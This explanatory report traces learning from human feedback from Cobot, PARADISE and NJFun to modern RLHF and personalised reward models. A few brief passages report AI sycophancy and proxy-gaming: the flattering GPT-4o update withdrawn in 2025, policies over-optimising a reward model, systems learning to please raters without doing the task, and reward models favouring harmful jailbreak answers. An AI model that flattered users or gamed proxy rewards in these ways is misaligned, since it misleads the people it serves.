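# Learning from human feedback before language models: robots, dialogue systems and recommenders, and what RLHF kept of them

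## What learning from human feedback means, and how RLHF does it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to score well on a learned prediction of human judgements. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare answers from the language model, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

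RLHF became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By then, engineers had spent more than twenty years building systems that learned from people's reactions. They had trained robots and game characters with praise and scolding, tuned telephone systems based on whether callers got what they needed, and ranked web pages by what people clicked.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, instead of a teacher's explanation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the two possible actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each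 state. It starts out random, so the temperature fluctuates, but over many trials the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that have earned more reward.

Rewards often come late. Suppose the room is at 65°F and the heater adds one degree per step. If the heater stays on, the first point arrives three steps later, when the room reaches 68°F. A discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much that later point counts now. At 0.8, it counts as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half a point. At 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the algorithm would value heating a cold room and leaving it cold equally, since neither earns anything immediately.

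Work on human trainers often uses two other terms. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in the same situation. While the thermostat still acts at random, "heater on" at 65°F has a clear positive advantage. Once the policy always turns the heater on at 65°F, the same action has an advantage of zero, because it is no better than what the policy already does. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data collected while another was running, as when an engineer improves a new thermostat using the old one's logs.

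A contextual bandit is the same problem with only one choice to make. For example, a hotel might set the heating once for each new guest, based on the weather forecast, and ask in the morning whether the guest slept well. The forecast is the context, the setting is the choice and the guest's answer is the reward. Tonight's setting has no effect on who arrives tomorrow, so there are no future rewards to discount. But the hotel still learns only about the setting it chose, so to find out whether guests would sleep better two degrees cooler, it has to try that setting on a guest.

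### What people's reactions reveal

An engineer can write down a thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for "a helpful answer" or "a tidy kitchen", so designers rely on human feedback. The most direct method, which several early systems used, is to have a person give the reward for each action. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) call this usually impractical because the person has to respond often and immediately, and few people can give consistent numbers for long.

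Praise and scolding are evaluative feedback: they signal how good a person thinks a behaviour was. They are quick to give and need no expertise beyond knowing what one likes. But a trainer who says "bad" has not said what would have been better, and it may be unclear which of the last few actions the trainer meant. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that absolute judgements tend to depend on the current policy as an implicit baseline. A trainer may therefore praise a clumsy step on the first day but not a week later, once the learner has improved.

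Ratings show how much better a person thinks one answer is than another, so five stars and two stars give more information than a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. But two people who think equally well of an answer may give it different ratings, and the same person's use of the scale can drift over an afternoon.

Pairwise preferences avoid rating scales by asking people only which of two outputs or behaviours is better. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people find such judgements easier to supply than ratings, with less bias and inconsistency. But each judgement contains little information. A preference for A over B doesn't show whether A is much better or only slightly better, or whether either is good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a preference dataset is often not correct, only better than the alternatives offered. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Early RLHF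 work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", then reduced each judgement to a win or loss before training. That seems to have discarded useful information, since *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that graded comparisons have outperformed strictly binary ones.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that makes the behaviour preferable to the original, such as a person pushing a robot into the right position. Every correction therefore contains a comparison and also shows a direction in which to improve. Correcting demands more of the person, who has to know what better behaviour looks like and be able to produce it. For example, far fewer people can repair a bad translation than can tell that it reads badly.

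Clicks, by contrast, are implicit feedback, behaviour that a designer reads as a judgement though the person did not give it as one. Someone who clicks on a headline wants to read the story, not to teach a system. Such data is plentiful and cheap to collect, but a designer has to guess what it means. A reader may stay on a page for a long time because they are absorbed or because they are confused. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists page-view time, closing a tab and repeating a question to a chatbot among the signals that developers adopt without asking how those signals will interact with the product once a model has trained on them.

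*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts the kinds of feedback in the research literature and separates feedback people volunteer from feedback they give on request. When a paid worker rates every answer on a list, the developer has chosen which answers get rated. With optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, users make that choice. They mostly press neither, and the answers they do rate are probably weighted towards the very good and the very bad. The developer can't tell from this data whether the unrated answers were fine or just not worth the effort of complaining about.

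### Turning comparisons into scores

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number, and a comparison is not one. RLHF bridges the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score r, and it turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other:

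P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and no particular score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable.

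In practice the scores are unknown and the comparisons are known, so developers run the formula backwards. They train a reward model, a learned predictor of the reward or preference a person would give, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, meaning the penalty that training tries to shrink, is

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

With the earlier scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model gave to the option the person did not choose, so a choice it rated at 27% pushes the scores almost three times as hard as one it rated at 73%.

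The formula treats disagreement as noise. Suppose a hundred people compare A and B, and 73 choose A. The best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is about 1, whether all hundred were unsure or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 just as firmly preferred B. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75% in the main early studies, and suspect that the disagreement comes from real differences between users as well as mistakes.

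### The three steps of RLHF

The standard RLHF recipe, which OpenAI set out for InstructGPT in 2022, starts from a language model trained only to continue text.

1. Train on examples. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This teaches it to answer a question instead of adding further questions to it. Lambert puts the scale at about 10,000 examples.
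2. Fit a reward model to comparisons. The trained model produces several answers to each prompt, people mark which they prefer, and the developers fit the scores as above. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's comparisons covered some 33,000 prompts.
3. Optimise the policy against the reward model. The language model, now in the role of policy, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, minus a cost (the KL penalty) for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

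In the third step, the policy trains without human involvement, using a fixed model that predicts how people would judge its outputs. Its score can keep improving after those predictions have stopped being accurate.

The third step is also less like the thermostat than its name suggests. The prompt is the state, the whole answer counts as one action, and one reward arrives at the end, normally without discounting. Lambert and colleagues describe this as a contextual bandit. One can also treat each word as a separate action, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, but the reward still comes only when the answer is complete. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the last answer, so RLHF in its usual form cannot credit an answer for what the user does next, such as asking a better question or coming back a week later. Developers can instead model a conversation as a longer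 sequence of choices.

Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several methods developers use after a model's first training, alongside imitation of examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Many developers have also replaced some of the human comparisons with judgements from other AI models, and some fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. The three steps are still the common reference point.

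### Older ideas and three communities

Much of this is older than computing. Lambert and colleagues begin with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662 that advised weighing a good or an evil together with its probability, then turn to Jeremy Bentham, who held that everything in life could be measured on one scale. The word "reward" comes from psychologists' experiments on animal behaviour. The mathematics of adding up future reward comes from control theory, especially Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. Control engineers mostly worked on problems with a definite best answer, such as using the least energy. Human preferences shift with time and context, and economists still dispute whether one person's can be added to another's. Lambert and colleagues see the main risk of RLHF in taking much the same optimisation methods from problems with a known optimum and applying them to language.

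Before anyone trained large language models on human feedback, three research communities had worked on learning from people, largely separately. Roboticists and builders of game agents wanted people who could not program to be able to teach a machine a task. They published at conferences on artificial intelligence, autonomous agents and human–robot interaction, and their feedback came from a trainer who watched the machine and knew that the job was to teach it. Dialogue researchers wanted telephone systems that helped callers do what they had called to do. They published in speech and computational linguistics, and relied on callers, who might answer a question about the service afterwards but had not called to teach the system. Search and recommendation engineers wanted pages that people would use. They published at conferences on data mining, information retrieval and the web, and learned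 from users who did not know they were teaching. The separation has continued since then. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on human feedback from 2008 to 2024, and none of the ten venues they name specialises in search or recommendation.

That makes it hard to tell what RLHF owes to whom. The historian Quentin Skinner warned in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) that when an argument in a later work reminds historians of an earlier work, they may wrongly conclude that the later writer had it in mind, and start to speak of influence. People often arrive at the same idea independently. The sociologist Merton (1963) observed that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered even this fact. In 2011, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences, a precursor of RLHF. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa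 tutkimuksessa*, goes further than Skinner and argues that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove.

An earlier idea counts as carried over if RLHF's builders took it up and there is a documented link: a citation at the point where they use the idea, an author who worked on both, shared code, or their own account of where they got it. This standard is easier to meet than proof of influence, and more useful here. A mention in a long list of related work is weak evidence, since it shows only that somebody knew the paper existed. An idea counts as rediscovered if it turns up again in RLHF with no documented link. That verdict is always provisional, because researchers can pick up ideas from talks or previous jobs without recording the source. The name RLHF came into use only around 2021, so a search for it misses earlier work on the same thing.

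This report counts an idea as lost if it is absent from standard RLHF practice, meaning the three steps as developers ordinarily run them. An idea revived only in research papers still counts as lost until it becomes part of that practice. The evidence is thinnest for these judgments, because companies publish little about how they train their leading models, and one of them may routinely use an idea that appears in no public recipe.

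## Cobot, a chat-room agent rewarded by its users (2000)

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded in 1990 at the Xerox PARC research laboratory. It is laid out as a mansion, and its users build and describe the rooms themselves. People in the same room share a chat channel, where they can talk or perform actions by typing verbs. For example, when a user types "comfort buster", everyone in the room sees a line saying that the user comforts Buster. By 2000 LambdaMOO had nearly 5,000 active accounts, and many of its users had known each other for years.

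In September 1999 a program called Cobot logged in to LambdaMOO as a user. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people. At first it only responded to others. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom and told people their own on request. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) recall in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that some users competed to climb its list of favourite "playmates", while others complained about the extra noise. In May 2000 the builders let Cobot act unprompted and gave users a way to train it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe the results in *Cobot*.

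### Nine actions, and a hug or a spank

Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, one of which was to stay silent. Four others started a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics section of the *Boston Globe*. Two more began a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot built each roll call from a noun or a verb phrase in the recent conversation. It could also comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had not yet seen interact.

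Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at Cobot, and the software credited the signal to its latest unprompted action. Users had long been hugging and spanking Cobot, so the builders also counted such verbs as feedback, with less weight. Cobot still answered people when they spoke to it, but if a user rewarded a witty reply, the software credited the reward to whatever unprompted action had come before it.

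### A separate learner for each user

Cobot received feedback from many people, and its builders chose to have it learn a separate value function for each user, from that user's feedback alone, rather than a single one for the whole community. A value function estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation.

Cobot's builders gave each user a separate learner for three reasons. First, people in the Living Room had different tastes, so Cobot needed to take account of who was there. A single learner given a list of everyone present would have had to learn that the list mattered. Second, the list would have made learning slow, and the builders thought users would soon give up if their training had no visible effect. About 250 users, each present or absent, can form an astronomical number of combinations, and Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month.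 Third, the builders expected a few people to give far more feedback than everyone else, and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved towards the rest.

Each turn then went as follows.

1. Cobot noted which users were in the room.
2. For each of them it worked out a policy, a probability for each of the nine actions. The policy depended on such things as how active the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were there, and whether a round of roll calls was under way.
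3. It mixed these policies into one set of probabilities and drew an action.
4. Any feedback that arrived before the next action updated only the learner belonging to the person who gave it.

Mixing the users' policies limited each person's influence. Suppose one user's policy gives a certain roll call a probability of 0.99, while four other people in the room have no preferences, so their policies each give it one in nine, or 0.11. If the five policies have equal weight, Cobot makes that roll call about 29% of the time. Further feedback from the first user can make that user's policy more extreme but can't increase its weight, and the policy stops counting when the user leaves.

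For the mathematics, the Cobot team refers readers to *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, by team member Shelton. He imagines a home entertainment system with a reward dial for each resident. Someone who turns the dial twice as far should not get twice the control, because a reward of two from one person has no fixed relation to a reward of two from another.

Adding up the rewards can also leave one person with nothing. In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent moves around two loops that meet at a junction. One person rewards trips round the left loop, and the other rewards trips round the right. An agent that maximises the total reward can circle the left loop forever, since switching wouldn't increase the total. Shelton's algorithm learned to pick a loop at random each time the agent reached the junction, so both people got some of what they wanted.

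### Five months in the Living Room

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000 Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, about one every three and a half minutes. In all, 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or one in twenty. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, called User M in the paper, gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the actions that received any.

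For most users, the learned policy continued to choose the nine actions about equally often. Isbell and colleagues were not surprised, since most people had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference and may not have had one. But user M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M came to choose them with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback on only 69 actions and preferred comments on the mood of the room. The policy for S chose those with probability 0.38, more than three times what an even split would give. Cobot's actual behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls whenever M was in the room and returned to a more even mixture when M left.

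A few people's preferences depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there. P's preferences there apparently differed from those P showed around other users.

However, the experiment looked like a failure by the usual measure of reinforcement learning, because Cobot's average reward fell over time when it should have risen. Cobot's developers gave two explanations. First, LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and something that amused them in May could irritate them by August. Second, users stopped giving feedback once they were satisfied, because they saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot or to punish an occasional mistake. Both M and S gave less feedback over time, even as Cobot's policies came to match their preferences.

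The evidence for drift came mostly from the authors' own experience of LambdaMOO, and they admitted that it was hard to quantify. The case that users went quiet because they were satisfied is somewhat better, since punishment declined along with reward, which would be surprising if users were growing hostile. But users who had lost interest in training a chat program would also have given less of both, and the experiment had no comparison group that could separate boredom from contentment. In either case, average reward is a poor measure of success when the reward comes from volunteers. The authors relied instead on whether a user's feedback, the policy learned from it and Cobot's behaviour in that user's presence agreed, and found that they agreed closely for M and S.

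### From AT&T Labs to TAMER

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), an early version of the Cobot paper, lists all five authors at AT&T Labs, which was also a centre of early research on dialogue systems that learn. Two of the five, Satinder Singh and Michael Kearns, worked on NJFun, a telephone system that learned from its callers, so at least here, some of the same people studied learning from praise and scolding and learning from callers. The Cobot paper cites NJFun as an earlier case of learning from people one at a time.

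Another of the five, Peter Stone, later created TAMER with Bradley Knox, a method in which an agent learns to predict its trainer's approval. Their 2009 paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, cites Cobot as evidence that a trainer's feedback changes over time. Their agent learns nothing from silence, because a silent trainer may be distracted or may have stopped because the result was satisfactory. A later paper on the method, *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, credits Cobot with showing that people could personalise an agent through reward.

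Standard RLHF avoids the problem of users not giving feedback by paying raters to judge answers. It handles shifts in people's preferences less well, because the reward model doesn't change until someone collects new comparisons.

### One reward model or many

Standard RLHF pools feedback from different people, an option that Cobot's builders had rejected. It trains a single reward model, which receives no information about who made which choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the result as a generic reward that collapses people's differing preferences. Standard practice thus dropped the idea of learning a separate reward for each person, although researchers have returned to it since about 2023.

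Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the effect of pooling different people's preferences. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences, including whether it should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and would slightly rather read something else, while the other 20% may not be able to afford college without the grant. The answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons and gets the lower score, however much it matters to the people who want it.

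In general, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover an answer's average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Under a Borda count, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Shelton tried to prevent this in 2000 with an algorithm that worked out each person's best vote given everyone else's, so that nobody could do better by lying.

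Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13.4%, though its accuracy at judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% against 68.2%. Without this cautious scoring, the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts, more than the standard model, so the improvement came from the scoring. The raters disagreed because they had different instructions, so the test is weak evidence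 about differences in personal taste.

A chatbot that can tell when people disagree about an answer still has to work out what its current user wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a network that estimates a user's tastes from a few of that user's comparisons. The reward model takes this estimate as an extra input, so a long answer can score well for someone who likes detail and badly for someone who likes brevity. Comparisons do not fix the scale of a reward, so the learned rewards can be much larger for some users than for others, which is the same problem as with Shelton's dials. Poddar and colleagues had to rescale the rewards before training a policy. On language datasets with conflicting preferences, they report improvements of 10 to 25% over existing methods in predicting what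 users would choose.

Work of this kind needs data that records who made each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating from its 1,500 participants to a pseudonymous identity and a detailed profile. It concentrates on questions of value on which people often disagree, which is where personal reward models should be most likely to help.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that modelling users' individual preferences did not improve predictions of their choices, which is the best evidence for pooling so far. They split each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, then removed the deviations. They tested this on PRISM and on 200 users from a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the shared part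 predicted unseen choices with about 67% accuracy, 3 percentage points better than the ready-made reward model they started from. Removing the personal parts changed the accuracy by 0.07 points, which is within the noise. For new users, adding a personal part learned from five comparisons made the predictions 1.2 points worse. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else.

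Earlier papers had reported more encouraging results. LoRe, a personalisation method, had higher published accuracies, but Eldagla and colleagues report, after corresponding with its developers, that a bug in its data preparation had affected those figures. They also checked that their own method could find personal tastes where these existed. Among artificial users with strongly conflicting preferences, a user's own reward predicted 91% of choices, while a shared reward predicted only 52%.

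The method detects only preferences that appear as simple directions in the internal representation of one existing reward model, which had no information about individual users. An average can also fail to reveal a user like User M. If a personal model improved predictions for one user in 200 by 30 points, the average would rise by 0.15 points, less than the measurement uncertainty.

Lack of data is an obvious possible cause. As *PerSPL* (2026) points out, a shared model can learn from everyone's judgements, while a personal one depends on the few that a single user supplies. Cobot had the same problem with its 218 occasional trainers. But Eldagla and colleagues saw no gain even among users with 250 comparisons or more, so scarcity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Comparisons may be an inefficient way to learn about a user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a system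 that ranks candidate texts using a profile of the user's content, without any preference judgements from that user. It did as well as variational preference learning on data from Amazon, Yelp and Google, though the test measured overlap with a reference text rather than user satisfaction.

It is also hard to tell when personalisation has worked. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalised answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

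Another argument for pooling is that raters who do not share a mistake can outvote those who do. A reward model fitted to one person learns whatever that person rewards, which may include agreement with their mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a related point that, although pooling gave too little weight to the students who needed the grant, a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The risk depends on what the system personalises. Giving User M more roll calls was harmless, and so is a chatbot that learns to keep its answers short for someone, but one that learns which medical or political claims a person enjoys hearing could do harm. Pooling does not protect against a weakness that most people share, such as a liking for praise, as OpenAI found with the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

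## Telephone dialogue systems that learned from callers, 2000–2016

Cobot's users wanted amusement, so only they could judge whether it had done well. When someone phones a timetable service to find a train, an engineer can also check the call log to see whether the system told the caller about the right one. Dialogue researchers therefore had two measures of success, the caller's opinion and what the system had delivered, and these differed more than the researchers had expected.

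A spoken dialogue system of that period worked in stages. A speech recogniser turned the caller's words into text, with many mistakes, and gave each guess a confidence score. A dialogue manager then chose the next move, such as asking for a destination, checking a doubtful word or reading out a result, and a synthesiser spoke it. Researchers wanted the dialogue manager to learn these choices from callers, which required a reward.

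### PARADISE, a formula for satisfaction

In the 1990s designers could measure many things about a call but had no agreed way to weigh them against each other. In 1995, for example, Danieli and Gerbino compared two train-timetable systems. The first asked callers to confirm what it had recognized. The second included what it had recognized in its next question and relied on callers to correct any mistakes. The first system succeeded more often, but its calls lasted about twice as long, and nobody could say whether the extra success was worth the extra time.

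Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to settle such questions by asking callers how satisfied they were. People carry out assigned tasks by phone and then fill in a survey. The researchers fit a formula that predicts the survey score from measurements of the call:

Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. N subtracts each measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that seconds and utterances can be compared. Linear regression finds the weights α and w that bring the predictions closest to the callers' scores.

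Kappa corrects for luck. If P(A) is the share of items, such as the departure city, that the system got right, and P(E) is the share it would have got right by chance, then

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

A system that gets 79.5% of items right, where chance would give 7.9%, has a κ of 0.716 / 0.921, or about 0.78. Correcting for chance lets designers compare systems whose tasks differ in difficulty.

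Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data, loosely modelled on the two timetable systems. The fitted weights were 0.40 for task success and 0.78 for repairs, so the brisk system scored higher, at 0.44 against −0.44, although it completed fewer tasks. With only 16 imaginary callers the difference was not statistically significant, but the example shows that PARADISE will give a higher score to a system that gives more wrong answers if callers mind tedious corrections more than wrong answers.

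Once researchers have the weights, the formula predicts satisfaction from the measurements, so they no longer need the survey. That makes PARADISE an early reward model, and Walker soon used it as one to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone (*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, 2000). Walker collected 219 dialogues from 73 users, fitted a PARADISE formula, and used its score for each finished dialogue as the reward.

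PARADISE's inventors had warned against applying a formula fitted on one system to another, and later work supported this warning. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), Hajdinjak and Mihelič applied the method to two rounds of calls to a weather service, with 76 and 68 callers. A hidden person did the speech understanding so that recognition errors would not mask other effects. For each round, Hajdinjak and Mihelič fitted a formula to the survey answers about the dialogue manager. In the first round, the best predictors were how often the system had no data to offer, how often it steered callers to data it did have, and whether callers thought they had completed the task. The second round's formula used four different predictors, including κ and how often the system checked earlier information.

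The comparison is a little unfair to PARADISE, because a person managed the dialogue in the first round and software managed it in the second, so callers may really have cared about different things. But anyone who trains a system on a fitted formula has the same problem, since training changes the system. The formulas also accounted for only 59% and 46% of the variation in scores, and for only 39% and 34% before Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers.

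The survey had critics too. PARADISE adds up the answers to its eight questions, which cover topics such as the pace of the conversation and whether the caller would use the system regularly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič recount Hone and Graham's objection that the sum is meaningful only if all eight questions measure the same thing, which would need evidence. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, found that researchers mostly put such measures together ad hoc and rarely validated them.

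In a field trial of a home-banking service, with about 700 dialogues from more than 300 people, 97% of users reported that they had completed their assigned tasks, but Larsen found that only 74% had. Satisfaction may depend on whether callers think they succeeded. If so, a formula fitted to satisfaction will reward a system even when it gives callers the wrong balance, as long as they believe it is right.

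### NJFun learns when to ask and when to check

NJFun told callers about things to do in New Jersey. Singh and Kearns, from the Cobot team, developed it with Marilyn Walker and Diane Litman, two of PARADISE's inventors, but the team trained it on a simpler reward based on whether the call had completed its task. *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) reports the experiment.

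A caller gave NJFun a type of activity, a town and a time of day, and it searched a database of 149 entries. The team wrote every prompt by hand, and NJFun learned how to make two kinds of decision. The first was whether the caller or the system should lead. NJFun could open with a general offer of help and let the caller say everything at once, or ask for one item at a time, which made the speech easier to recognise. The second was whether to confirm an item it had just heard or move on.

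Designers disagreed about both. Confirmation catches errors but lengthens the call, and how often it is worth the extra time depends on the recogniser, the callers and how the conversation has gone so far. Singh, Litman and colleagues note in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002) that some people enjoy even needless confirmation because it assures them that the system understands them.

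1. They reduced each moment of a call to six facts: which item NJFun was working on, whether it had a value for that item, how reliable the value was, how often it had asked, how it had set the recogniser, and whether earlier items had caused trouble. These six facts were the state.
2. They built a training version that chose at random wherever a decision was open. They allowed only options that would make sense to a caller, so that every call could still succeed.
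3. They asked 54 colleagues to carry out six tasks each, which produced 311 dialogues. Each one scored +1 if NJFun ended up with exactly the activity, town and time on the task sheet, and −1 otherwise.
4. From the logs they counted how often each choice in each state led to each following state.
5. They computed the best choice in every state and built a test version that always made it.

The computation in the last step uses a standard equation of reinforcement learning:

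Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. R is the immediate reward, which was zero until the call ended. P is the probability of moving to state s′, estimated from the counts, and "max" means the system chooses the best action from then on. The discount factor γ made little difference, so the team did not discount (γ = 1).

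Suppose NJFun has recognized a town name with low confidence, and that in the training calls, asking the caller to confirm it led to a state worth 0.4 three times out of four and to a state worth −0.2 otherwise. Confirming is then worth 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.25. If moving on is worth 0.1, the learned policy is to confirm.

The open decisions allowed about 2⁴² different policies, or more than four trillion. Designers had traditionally built complete systems and compared them, and could never have tested more than a handful. NJFun's method got more information from each call because one dialogue gave evidence about every decision in it. It also used what the caller said several turns later to evaluate a question, which standard RLHF does not do.

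Another 21 colleagues then made 124 calls to the test version. Task completion rose from 52% to 63%, a difference that just missed statistical significance at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.059). On a looser measure that gave partial credit, the average score rose from 1.72 to 2.18 out of 3 (p = 0.029).

These gains are over a system that chose its actions at random. To compare NJFun with designs that experts favoured, the team used the training calls whose random choices happened to match one of five fixed policies. The learned policy outperformed four of them, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.06, but each estimate came from 5 to 15 calls. The difference from the fifth policy, which always let the caller lead and always confirmed, was not statistically significant.

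Callers' opinions did not improve along with task completion. After each call, they said whether they would use NJFun regularly, whether it was easy to use and understood them, whether they knew what they could say, and whether the experience was good, bad or in between. None of the five averages changed significantly. Willingness to use the system went from 2.87 to 2.72 on a five-point scale, and ease of use from 3.38 to 3.39. Fewer callers gave answers at either extreme, which the team could not explain.

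With 21 test callers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in opinion. Still, completion rose by 11 percentage points without a visible improvement in any of the opinion measures, so a team that wants happier callers has to measure their satisfaction separately, and perhaps train for it. But a reward based on opinion has its own risk. If callers like extra confirmation for its own sake, a system trained on their ratings may learn to supply it whether or not it completes their task.

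Measuring task completion avoided that risk only because the experimenters had written the task sheets. A member of the public who phones about wineries has no task sheet, so the software can't check whether the call did what the caller wanted.

### Callers who misjudged their own calls

A group at the University of Cambridge spent years on this problem, using a telephone system that recommended local restaurants and pubs. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained the system directly on callers' ratings. They hired callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A typical task was to find a pub that allowed children and had a television, and get its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of the call, callers pressed 1 if they believed they had succeeded and 0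 if not. The reward was 20 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus the number of turns, so a six-turn call earned 14 if it succeeded and −6 if it failed.

Comparable systems had needed on the order of 100,000 dialogues, so developers had trained them on simulated callers. The Cambridge team needed far fewer because they used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values at similar points. The system could apply what it learned about confirming in one situation to similar situations. The method also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which is large where the system has seen nothing similar. After 680 calls, the policy performed about as well as one trained on a simulator that had taken several person-years to build.

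The team then let the system keep learning for 2,960 calls by 252 people over 24 days. Its performance slowly rose and fell instead of levelling off as they had expected. From around call 1,500, callers' ratings also diverged from the objective measures of success. To find out why, the team compared three policies. A call counted as complete only if the system had given everything on the task sheet.

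| Policy | Calls | Rated a success | Fully complete | Complete calls rated a success | Incomplete calls rated a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 114 | 36% | 18% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning from live callers | 2,960 | 77% | 54% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on simulated callers | 466 | 86% | 64% | 94% | 68% |

Callers judged about a quarter of incomplete calls successful with the random policy, and more than two thirds with the policy trained on simulated callers. Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily notice failure when a system behaves irrationally, but find it harder to tell success from failure when it behaves sensibly, and then lean towards success. Callers also made the opposite mistake with the random policy, marking down a fifth of the complete calls, apparently because the rest of the conversation had been so odd.

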